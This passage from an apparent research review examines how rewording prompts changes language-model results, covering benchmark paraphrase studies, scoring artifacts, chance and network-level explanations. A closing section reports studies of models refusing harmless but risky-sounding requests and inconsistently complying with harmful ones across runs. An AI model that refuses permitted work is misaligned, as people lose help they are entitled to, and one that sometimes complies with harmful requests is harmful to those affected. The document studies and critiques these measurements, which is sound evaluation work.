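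The rewording may have made the MMLU questions harder for anyone, which would lower the scores of all competent models by about the same amount. All 18 models that scored above 60% on the original questions lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, whichever company had made them. But a habit common to all models, such as relying on standard terms, could produce the same pattern. On SQuAD, where Llama had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, synonyms lowered scores by only 0.7 points more than restructuring did. The two methods also differed in how much text they changed, because Llama could replace many words in a question, while restructuring affected only main clauses that met the conditions of a rule.

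Larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of a model's size and the points it lost. Kostić and colleagues infer that size can make models more fragile. Much of the correlation, however, arises because larger models scored further above guessing and so had more points to lose. Gemma 3 270M scored 13% on the original questions, already below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Llama 3.2 3B was 33 points above guessing and lost 7.0 of them, or 21%. Qwen3-235B lost more points but a smaller share, 9.4 of the 60.5 it had above guessing, or 16%.

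### Paraphrases that models write

Romanou and colleagues found much smaller effects. They had GPT-4o reword the questions in three ways: by changing words, by changing sentence structure, and without any rule. Averaged over six benchmarks, the most harmful of the three lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points and the open models' scores by at most 1.2. GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points, but it also fell by 4.8 when the prompt included extra text such as a persona or an emotional phrase, so paraphrasing may not be the specific cause.

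Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. Its score on MMLU fell by 9.3 points when Kostić and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, but GPT-4o's most harmful paraphrases lowered its score by only 0.9 points in the other study. MMLU is the only benchmark the studies share, but a tenfold difference for the same model suggests that the method of rewording matters a great deal.

Romanou and colleagues give two possible explanations for the small losses. Models may be robust to free rewording, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier, by replacing odd phrasing with standard phrasing or by writing in a style that other models handle well. Some paraphrases raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by about 3 points, which supports the second explanation, since a neutral rewording shouldn't raise scores. But each prompt was run only once, so chance may have contributed.

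Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing from any of the paraphrases. If they had made the questions easier, its score should have risen, so the result fits real robustness better. However, easier language and small losses of information may have canceled each other out.

Llama wrote the harmful synonyms, so a rewording isn't easier just because a model wrote it. Replacing words one at a time produces unusual phrases like "Ladder of necessities", whereas a model that rewrites a whole question freely tends toward common ones. Neither method randomly samples the ways people would ask, so the variance it produces may be too high or too low. To find out which applies to them, the testers of the support assistant could ask twenty people to write the request about the wedding shoes in their own words, have a model write twenty more versions, run each version several times, and compare the two sets of results.

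### Clinical questions and checks of meaning

In medicine, a small change of wording can alter the right answer, so medical researchers have paid more attention to checking that reworded prompts keep their meaning. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) started with 200 multiple-choice questions in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* GPT-4o-mini reworded each question in ten prescribed ways, such as expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones, or recasting the question, but left the answer options and their order unchanged.

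Three entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another, then compared each rewording with its original. The comparison has to run in both directions. In an example from *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025), "My chihuahua is sick" implies "My dog is sick", but the reverse holds only if the listener knows which dog it is. A one-way check would accept a rewording that drops the breed.

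Alkaeed and colleagues kept a rewording if at least two of the three models gave a probability of 85% or more in both directions. Of 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed those independently. The language models rejected 23, and the clinician reinstated eight of them, leaving 1,761.

The researchers gave these questions to 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, some of them trained further on medical texts. Depending on the model and the set of questions, a rewording changed the answer 7% to 17% of the time. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The medical models were not consistently steadier than the general ones. Recasting the question and switching to everyday language had the most effect, while abbreviations and the passive voice had less.

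The changed answers cluster on a minority of questions. On one of the two sets, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 7% of rewordings, and each question had about nine rewordings. If every rewording had the same 7% chance of changing the answer, 1 − 0.93⁹ = 48% of questions would have at least one changed answer. The model got 80% of the original questions right, and changing a right answer makes it wrong, so correctness would change on at least 38% of questions. It changed on only 20%.

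Some of this instability came from storing each parameter in 4 bits, which the researchers did to save memory. At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 3% of rewordings instead of 7%, and its correctness changed on 12% of questions instead of 20%. Differences for most other models were smaller, and in a few cases the 4-bit model was steadier. A company should therefore test the version it will deploy. The figures are also limited to small models that had to pick an option without reasoning first.

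*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), by the same lead author, used a looser check. It replaced medical terms with related ones and compared the results by cosine similarity. A program turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers), and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Texts about the same subject often score high even when they contradict each other, as "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may do. In one of the paper's examples, "auscultation" (listening to the sounds of the body) becomes "stethoscope".

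On samples of 100 questions, GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99% to 96% after word changes and to 94% after structural changes. The check on the reworded prompts was loose, so some of this small decline may come from prompts that no longer made sense. Alkaeed acknowledges that similarity scores can miss negation, timing and the stage of a disease.

A loose check can make a model look twice as unstable as it is. Suppose that a faithful rewording changes the answer 5% of the time and one with a different meaning changes it 50% of the time. If 11% of rewordings have a different meaning (the share that the entailment models removed), the measured rate is 0.89 × 5% + 0.11 × 50% ≈ 10%. A model that reads carefully may even do worse than a careless one, because it answers the altered question but is graded against the original answer.

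A check that is too strict has the opposite effect. Entailment models may reject a good translation into everyday language because few of the words match, leaving only the rewordings closest to the original. The clinician saw only rewordings that had passed the entailment check, so nobody knows how many of the 224 rejected ones were sound. For the support assistant, a person who knows the refund rules could review random samples of the accepted and rejected variants. The testers could then use the error rate in each group to correct the measured instability.

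### High scores and low variance

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied 132,000 prompts and report that prompts with high average scores also vary less. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each: two plain paraphrases, two with irrelevant background added, two in a different style, two that made the request vaguer, and two with typos and messy layout. The vaguer variants are not equivalent to the original instructions.

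Qwen-plus responded to all the prompts, and Grok-4-fast scored each response from 1 to 100. Grok scored all 11 responses to an instruction together, and its prompt required different scores even for subtle differences. This probably increased the variation in scores among responses of nearly equal quality.

For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean and the standard deviation of the 11 marks, and fitted a straight line:

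mean = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The line accounts for 70% of the variance in the means. The paper calls this a scaling law and suggests that the same features of language make a prompt both good and stable.

A link of this kind would be unavoidable with pass-or-fail results. If a share p of responses pass, the variance of the results is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. A cell that passes 98% of the time has about a tenth of the variance of a cell that passes 70% of the time, even if wording matters equally in both. Variance also shrinks at low pass rates, and a question that the model always gets wrong has none. To avoid counting such questions as stable, Sadrieh also calculates the variance over only the questions that the model answers correctly with at least one phrasing.

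Marks from 1 to 100 allow more freedom, since a model could get 60 for all 11 responses. But a few bad marks still lower the mean and raise the standard deviation at the same time. Suppose that a good response gets 93.6, and that six of the 11 prompts (the vague ones, the ones with irrelevant background and the messy ones) each lose D marks. Then:

- mean = 93.6 − 6D/11 = 93.6 − 0.545 D
- standard deviation = D × √(6 × 5)/11 = 0.498 D
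- mean = 93.6 − 1.095 × standard deviation

Instructions with different values of D would all lie on this line, which nearly matches the published one. The example shows that such a line can appear without any special feature that makes good prompts stable. It doesn't prove that the data arose this way, because the slope depends on how many prompts lose marks.

A minority of instructions with very poor responses probably produces much of the correlation. Xie and colleagues split the 12,000 instructions at the median of both measures, and 3,247 had an above-median mean score and a below-median standard deviation. The expected number would be 3,000 if the measures were unrelated, and about 4,900 if they followed bell curves with the reported correlation. For a typical instruction, then, an above-median score is only weak evidence of stability.

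Xie and colleagues also had a program rewrite prompts to include technical terms and explicit directions. The standard deviation of the marks fell in all six kinds of task. The last column below gives the standard deviation expected from the new mean alone, assuming that the standard deviation is proportional to the distance between the mean and 93.6.

| Task | Mean before and after | Standard deviation before and after | Expected from the new mean |
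|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 77.2, 83.2 | 13.0, 7.7 | 8.2 |
| Format conversion | 80.8, 84.7 | 11.8, 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5, 80.3 | 14.2, 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Mathematics | 75.7, 78.5 | 13.1, 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Health | 83.5, 81.5 | 8.7, 4.3 | 10.5 |
| Creative writing | 78.9, 72.6 | 9.1, 4.3 | 13.0 |

In the first four tasks, higher marks explain most or all of the improvement in stability. They can't explain it in health and creative writing, where the marks fell but the standard deviation still halved. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the added directions, which leave the model fewer ways to respond. In their coding example, the rewrite turns a request for a function that sorts a list into a request for one particular sorting method, QuickSort. The new prompt has fewer acceptable answers, so a tester should treat it as a different scenario rather than a variant.

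## Why prompts with the same meaning get different results

In one of Sclar and colleagues' tasks, replacing a colon with a space moved accuracy from 4% to 83%, while paraphrases written by GPT-4o lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than half a point. Effects this uneven are unlikely to have a single cause. They can come from the scoring, information that some prompts leave out, chance, or the way a network processes text. A tester needs to know which of these causes is present, because adding prompts reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a scoring error.

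### Scoring

Suppose the reference answer to the parcel question is "18 days". The model responds "18 days" with one template and "Eighteen days" with a chattier one. Both are correct, but a program that requires an exact match marks the second wrong. A program that measures word overlap gives it half credit, because only one of its two words appears in the reference. If every reference answer in a test had this form and the chatty template made the model spell out the number in 30% of its responses, the score would drop by 30 points under exact matching and by 15 under word overlap, even though those responses were still correct.

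Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that errors of this kind produced much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each benchmark. The multiple-choice templates differ in the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format. For NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, one template imitates a game show and another includes the line "Whisper your reply". Where a conventional scoring rule was available, the researchers compared it with scoring by Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave that model the question, the reference answer and the response, and had it judge whether the response matched the reference answer.

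Log-likelihood scoring, the conventional method for multiple-choice questions, took the most probable option as the answer without having the model write a response. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge read written responses instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Log-likelihood scoring probably works poorly with some templates. One asks for a response of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows the instruction starts with "I", and the probabilities of the options at that point are a poor guide to its choice.

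The same thing happened with two older models, so newer models being steadier doesn't explain it. The standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 3.9 to 1.0 for an early Mistral model. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, the change of scoring removed 94% of the variance between templates for Mistral, 98% for Llama 2 and more than 99.9% for Gemma 2. A judge isn't always necessary. The conventional scoring program for MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, recognizes equivalent formulas, and its results were as stable as the judge's.

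A model's total score can stay stable across prompts even when its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had three students check one model's responses to 50 questions from each benchmark, with all twelve templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA, the figure was 48%. Because people judged the responses, a rigid scoring rule can't explain these differences.

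The researchers take the 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter, which is reasonable for the average of a large benchmark. On ARC, 14% of the questions had mixed results. Suppose 140 of a test's 1,000 questions are unstable, and each is answered correctly with three templates out of four, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the total is √(140 × ¾ × ¼) ≈ 5 questions, or 0.5 points, which matches the judge's scores for Gemma 2. A cell with ten prompts would contain one or two such questions, and a change in one of them would move the cell's result by ten points.

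Judges also make mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when it judged its own answers, but 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, agreement between the judge and the students was about 0.98 or higher for multiple-choice questions but only 0.67 for NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories. The students agreed with one another only slightly more on NarrativeQA (0.69), so some of those answers were hard for anyone to judge. A support assistant's replies are more like NarrativeQA answers than multiple-choice letters. The judge's instructions are also a prompt, and *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for how sensitive judges are to their prompts.

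Models are still sensitive to prompt changes in later tests that score written responses. In *Brittlebench*, typos and extra spaces lowered Opus 4.5's score, although some of the drop may come from failures to extract its answers. In Kostić and colleagues' study, replacing words with synonyms slightly lowered the grades for free-form clinical answers. These results don't contradict those of Hua and colleagues, who varied the instructions and layout but not the questions. Better scoring seems to remove most of the very large effects of templates but leave smaller effects of wording, typos and extra spaces.

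### Missing information

Some prompts don't specify what kind of answer the tester wants. After "Review: A warm, funny film. Sentiment:", a model could reasonably write "heartfelt" or go on describing the film. A fuller prompt would include an instruction to determine the sentiment and answer either "positive" or "negative".

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that state the task and the possible labels. The tasks were to classify film reviews with two labels, to sort news articles into four topics, and to answer MMLU questions. They tested three Llama models, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over ten prompts, where the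 model's answer is the label to which it assigns the highest probability.

| Model and task | Minimal prompts | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base, film reviews | 69.2 ± 7.3 | 85.4 ± 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, MMLU | 43.6 ± 14.4 | 57.0 ± 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct, MMLU | 51.2 ± 20.7 | 68.9 ± 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B base, film reviews | 82.6 ± 5.1 | 77.6 ± 11.9 |

On MMLU, the added information removed nearly all the variation between prompts and raised the mean by 13 to 18 points. But with it, Llama 3.2 3B became less accurate on film reviews and varied more between prompts, and all three base models did worse on news topics with instructions than without.

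Minimal prompts may be so unreliable because the model gives nearly all the probability to words other than the labels. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the four news labels had average probabilities between 0.00005 and 0.00025 after a minimal prompt, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 after a prompt with instructions. The software picks the label with the highest probability, and a small change of format can easily reorder four tiny numbers. Across prompts, accuracy tended to be higher when the labels were more probable, but the correlation was much stronger for Llama 3.1 (0.76) than for Llama 2 (0.34).

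Pecher and colleagues also searched the models' written responses for the labels. On film reviews, the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 14% with minimal prompts and 91% with instructions, and its standard deviation fell from 15.4 to 1.3 points. The base version improved from 4% to 73%, but its standard deviation rose from 3.6 to 21.3 points. Its scores varied little with minimal prompts because almost every response failed, whatever the prompt.

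Solved examples supply much of the same information. Adding two examples per label to the minimal MMLU prompts raised the instruct model's score from 51.2% to 66.7% and cut the standard deviation from 20.7 to 2.4 points.

To find where in the network the answer gets lost, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In the middle layers, a classifier could identify the right label nearly as well after a minimal prompt as after a full one, but its accuracy fell toward the final layers. This suggests that a minimal prompt has little effect on how well the model represents the text and mostly affects how it turns that representation into an answer. However, the classifiers learned from labeled data, so they may detect information that the model cannot use.

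Missing information and scoring are overlapping explanations. Omitting the list of labels from a prompt does the most harm when the scoring software accepts only those labels, so the shares of variance that the two explanations account for can't be added together. Both apply mainly to small models and artificial prompts. Pecher and colleagues note that studies with well-specified prompts have also found large effects, though often after larger changes to the prompt.

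Customers often leave out details. "Came 12 days ago, can I still?" isn't equivalent to the complete parcel question, because a request for clarification is an acceptable reply to it. If the support assistant's testers write only complete messages, the assistant will probably seem more consistent to them than to customers. They could make completeness an attribute of their test messages, as with sloppy typing.

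### Chance

Chance affects a test score through the choice of questions as well as through variation between repeated runs. Any test uses a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have given a different score. Researchers who forget this and treat the words or sentences they tested as if there were no others commit what psychologists of language call the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

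GSM-Symbolic is a disputed example. Mirzadeh and colleagues built this benchmark by changing the names and numbers in 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, making 50 new versions of each. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Changing the numbers changes the correct answer, so the new versions are new scenarios rather than variants, but the statistical problem is the same for both.

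The score on the original problems depends on a single version of each. If a model can solve half of all versions, its score on one random version of each of the 100 problems has a standard deviation of up to √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5 points. A drop of that size on the other versions may only mean that the originals happened to be easier for the model.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each model they fitted this equation:

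log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × new + u(problem)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, "new" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and the coefficient b measures the drop. The term u stands for how easy or hard a problem is for the model, treated as a random draw from a larger population of problems. To estimate the uncertainty in b, the researchers resampled the 100 problems 2,000 times, as Romanou and colleagues did with their benchmarks, and refitted the equation each time. Each problem they drew came with all its versions, because 51 versions of one problem contain much less information than 51 different problems.

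Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The drop was statistically significant for eight models when each was tested separately. With 20 tests, though, about one false alarm is likely even if nothing has changed. After a correction for this, only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

Even phi-2's drop may have more to do with arithmetic than with reasoning. When it wrote a short program to do the calculation, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions. The new versions contain larger numbers, a difference Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered unimportant. Długosz and colleagues added number size to the equation, measured as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of a problem's numbers. The parcel question, with 30 and 12, would score 1.48 + 1.08 = 2.56, and a version with 300 and 120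 would score 4.56. With this term included, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

The other drops may also be real. The instruct version of Llama 3 8B lost 7.1 points and missed significance, while a model called Mathstral lost 6.9 and reached it, so the test evidently can't reliably detect drops of this size. If every model were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, at least 19 of the 20 would fall about once in 50,000 times. But the models aren't independent, because they all answered the same 100 problems. If the original problems are easier, for instance because their numbers are smaller, nearly all the models will fall together. The models may also have seen the originals in training. A small general drop is therefore likely, but its cause is unknown.

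The largest differences in the same study are too big to be chance. On the same original problems, the base version of Llama 3 8B solved 55% with the usual prompt, 21% when the prompt's solved examples had reworded solutions, and 16% when those solutions also had headings. Part of the drop comes from scoring, because the software looked for a final number and many of the responses were empty.

### The network

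None of this explains why a network should react to a separator in the first place. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach the question with calculus. Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into lists of numbers called hidden states, and the last of these determines the probabilities of the next token. Two equivalent prompts produce two states, h₀ and h₁. Let p be the probability of one particular token, such as the letter of the correct option. The derivation then has three steps:

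1. Near h₀, a straight line approximates the function (a first-order Taylor expansion): log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀). The gradient g lists how fast log p changes with each number in the state.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two such lists can't exceed the product of their lengths: |g · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.
3. If the right-hand side is close to zero, both prompts must give the token almost the same probability. If it is large, the probabilities may differ, but they don't have to.

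Suppose g is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and the states differ by (3, 4), which has length 5. The bound is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the change in log p is also 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.5, which multiplies the probability by about 12. If the states differ by (4, −3) instead, the bound is still 2.5, but the change in log p is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the states of equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the bound still grew. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, most of the network moved pictures of the same class closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models instead move equivalent prompts apart, and that nothing therefore forces their outputs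 to agree.

That comparison is uneven because the researchers scaled the image vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, while a distance of 70 is only possible without such scaling. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them grows even when their directions stay the same. The straight-line approximation also becomes less reliable as the distance grows, which Liu and Chu acknowledge, so the bound is an estimate, not a guaranteed limit.

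Liu and Chu then replaced one prompt's state at a chosen layer with the other prompt's and let the model continue. In Qwen 1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. They see this as evidence that the distance between the prompts' states causes the sensitivity. But some reduction is almost inevitable, because the two calculations share part of their input after the replacement.

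They divided the variation in logits, the scores that the software turns into probabilities, into a part due to the template and a part due to the question. Their most surprising result is that the template's part was larger in nine of the 11 models. But a template can change every score without changing the answer. For example, if a template raises the scores of options A to D from 1, 4, 2 and 0 to 6, 9, 7 and 5, the model still picks B. Four of the 12 templates end in "Answer:", after which a letter is the obvious next token, and the other eight end with the last option or an instruction. That difference probably moves the scores of all the letters together and accounts for some of the template's large share.

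In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for instability that may not show in the answers. They mask words in the question and the options, and record v = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct token. For example, "green hand" in "He is a green hand" means a beginner. Suppose v is −3 with both words masked, −2.5 with only "green" visible, −2 with only "hand" visible, and 1 with both visible. "Green" adds 0.5 and "hand" adds 1, which would bring v to −1.5. The remaining 2.5 comes from the combination, which they call an interaction. For a larger group of words, they subtract the contributions of all the smaller groups inside it in the same way.

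One example asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model's answer from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

To get a single number for each model, Qin and colleagues divide the change in each interaction by the average size of its two values, then average the results over the interactions that are large with at least one template. The number is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses its sign. In the example, the stable interaction scores 0.03 and the unstable one 2.

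The 50 open models tested scored between 1.27 and 1.75, although the templates differed only in details such as capitalization and separators. For a single interaction to score 1.27, it would have to grow to about four and a half times its size. When two templates led to different answers, about half of the large interactions changed sign. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

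These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. An interaction that falls from 0.11 to zero counts as much as one that goes from 0.9 to −0.9. The contributions also add up to the model's output by definition, as they would for any mathematical function, so they needn't correspond to steps in the model's calculation. In the measure's favor, the largest 3% to 5% of the interactions were enough to reproduce the output closely, and models with lower scores gave more consistent answers.

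The measure was generally lower for larger models and for instruct versions. It was also lower for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, than for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of them. Adding solved examples lowered it too, and for most models the first example made the largest difference. In all these comparisons, interactions between a few words were steadier when the measure was lower, but those involving more than two thirds of the words were almost as unstable as when it was higher.

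### Predicting an untested variant

Neither method can replace running the variant once to see whether the answer changes. Liu and Chu's bound requires the variant's hidden state, which only exists after the model has processed the variant, and a tester who rents a model over the internet usually can't see its hidden states. The question about eggs has nine words and four options, so Qin and colleagues' basic method needs 2¹³ = 8,192 masked versions for each template, although they describe ways to reduce this number.

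In most of Liu and Chu's models, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replaced words. *Brittlebench* similarly found that typos reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did, so a tester with a small budget should include some misspelled prompts. Liu and Chu also report that, within a family, models with a larger bound gave less consistent answers, but each family had only two or three models. Qin and colleagues' comparison of 50 models is better evidence that a large, dense, instruction-tuned model will usually be steadier than a small base model.

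For classification tasks, the label probabilities that Pecher and colleagues studied are a warning sign that is easy to check. A tester doesn't need to know the correct answers, and can reword any prompt after which all the labels are improbable.

Predicting which question's answer a particular variant will change is much harder. Sclar and colleagues found that accuracy in two formats is almost no help in predicting accuracy in a third format close to them. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this kind of prediction a task of its own, and reports that language models can write variations of a prompt but can't tell which ones work best. Interactions might help here if answers that look unstable with two templates also changed more often with a third. Testers with access to a model's probabilities could then use their extra variants on those questions.

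## Experiments on refusals, honesty and other safety behavior

Most research on equivalent prompts measures accuracy on questions with one right answer. Far fewer experiments test whether rewording changes a model's decision to refuse a request, tell the truth or follow its operator's wishes, and most of those have serious weaknesses. According to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the usual sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts. If a model fails on 75 of 150, the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 42% to 58%. Safety tests also rarely have an answer key, so researchers use a list of keywords or a judge model to classify responses as refusals or lies, and classification errors can look like sensitivity to the prompt.

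### Refusals of harmless requests

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to stab a balloon. A model's false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. This rate doesn't show whether the model refuses a few requests in every wording or many requests in one wording each.

To find out, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a collection called ParaGuard. They took 2,000 harmless but risky-sounding prompts from three public collections and generated five paraphrases of each, for instance by changing the level of formality or by making a keyword milder or harsher. About 10,700 prompts remained after automatic checks, including the originals. The researchers ran nine models on them at temperature zero and calculated a "confusion rate" for each model in five steps:

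1. Software labels a response as a refusal if it contains an expression such as "sorry" or "can't", and as an acceptance otherwise.
2. For each refused prompt, the software finds the five accepted prompts with the highest cosine similarity.
3. It compares the refused prompt with each of these five on three quantities. Drift is the distance between the vectors of matching tokens, shift is the difference in the probabilities the model gives the tokens, and contrast is the difference in how surprising the model finds the two texts overall.
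4. It combines them into a score: 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × shift + 0.5 × contrast.
5. The average of the five scores is the refused prompt's confusion index. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.

A pair with a drift of 0.8, a shift of 0.3 and a contrast of 0.9 scores 0.32 + 0.03 + 0.45 = 0.80. If the other four pairs average 0.70, the index is 0.72, and the refusal doesn't count as confused.

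| Model | False refusal rate | Mean confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 0.715 | 20.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but 204 of Mistral's refusals counted as confused, compared with two of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen refuses consistently, while small wording changes trigger contradictory refusals from Mistral in some areas.

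The hundredfold difference depends heavily on the cut-off of 0.75. The mean indices are fairly close, at 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, with standard deviations of 0.038 and 0.034. The cut-off is just above Mistral's mean but more than two standard deviations above Qwen's. If the indices are normally distributed, lowering the cut-off to 0.70 would give confusion rates of about 83% for Mistral and 19% for Qwen, a ratio of about four instead of a hundred. The researchers chose the cut-off and the three weights by trying many combinations.

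It is also doubtful that the index measures contradictory decisions. A high index means that the model processes two prompts differently, which it may do simply because they are different requests. The software looks for neighbors among all accepted prompts, not only paraphrases of the same request. If a model refuses a request in every wording, all five neighbors must be other requests, yet the refusal can count as confused.

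It would be easier to interpret a count of how many of the 2,000 requests the model accepts in some wordings and refuses in others. A model that refuses all six wordings of 83 requests has the same false refusal rate as one that refuses a single wording of each of 498 requests, but the count would be 0 for the first and 498 for the second. Mistral's 499 refusals are compatible with almost any count in between, so the published figures show only that it gave mixed decisions on at most a quarter of the requests.

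The paraphrases in Anonto and colleagues' study may not be equivalent. Like Alkaeed with medical prompts, they used cosine similarity, a loose check, and accepted any paraphrase that scored at least 0.60 against the original. Making a keyword harsher can change what the user is asking for. A safety check kept only prompts with a risk score between 0.30 and 0.70, which removed both the clearly safe and the clearly dangerous ones. OR-Bench, one of the three sources, contains requests that Beyer and colleagues consider ambiguous, such as a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. A model that refuses this request but helps with a milder version may be making a sensible distinction.

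The keyword labels also introduce errors. "Sorry to hear about your parcel, here is how to get a refund" would count as a refusal, and a refusal that uses none of the listed expressions would count as an acceptance. A model that apologizes a lot would therefore seem to refuse more often than it does.

Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral 7B's refusals were less often confused when the paraphrase looked risky (5 of 18, or 28%) than when it was safe (19 of 32, or about 60%). In another group of safe paraphrases, which shared fewer words with the original, only 3 of 11 refusals were confused. These numbers are too small to show that the risky appearance caused the difference.

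### Repeated runs of one request

Researchers have measured how refusals vary between runs of the same prompt more thoroughly than how they vary between wordings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that determine the random draws) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

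Across all 20 runs, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label, depending on the model. The share was 5% to 12% across the five runs at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% across the five runs at temperature 1.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how often fewer runs gave the same label as the majority of all 20, this time with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. A single run matched 92.5% of the time, the majority of three runs 95.1%, and the majority of ten 97.8%. The figures for more runs are somewhat too high because the runs come from the same 20 that define the majority, so all 20 would match it by definition. With the temperature fixed, one run matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

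The 92.5% agreement between a single run and the majority label is an average over two groups of requests. For 68% of the requests, all 20 runs got the same label, so a single run was always enough. All the mismatches came from the other 32%, where a single run differed from the majority 0.075/0.32 = 23% of the time.

How often the labels change also depends on the scoring. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests got more than one label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Some changes came from the judge alone. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and for nine of those requests the judge labeled the responses inconsistently. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge did so for only one of 643 requests.

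Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. For 89% of the 112 requests that Larsen's keyword search put in this category, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the most common label. The same was true of 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models are less consistent where it is unclear what counts as harmful. If that is right, a support assistant should be less consistent about a return that is one day late than about a clear case, and a cell full of borderline scenarios will need more runs than other cells.

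*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses fewer prompts but runs each one more times. Broadwater ran about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories on four models, including GPT-4o, up to 100 times each. The estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt.

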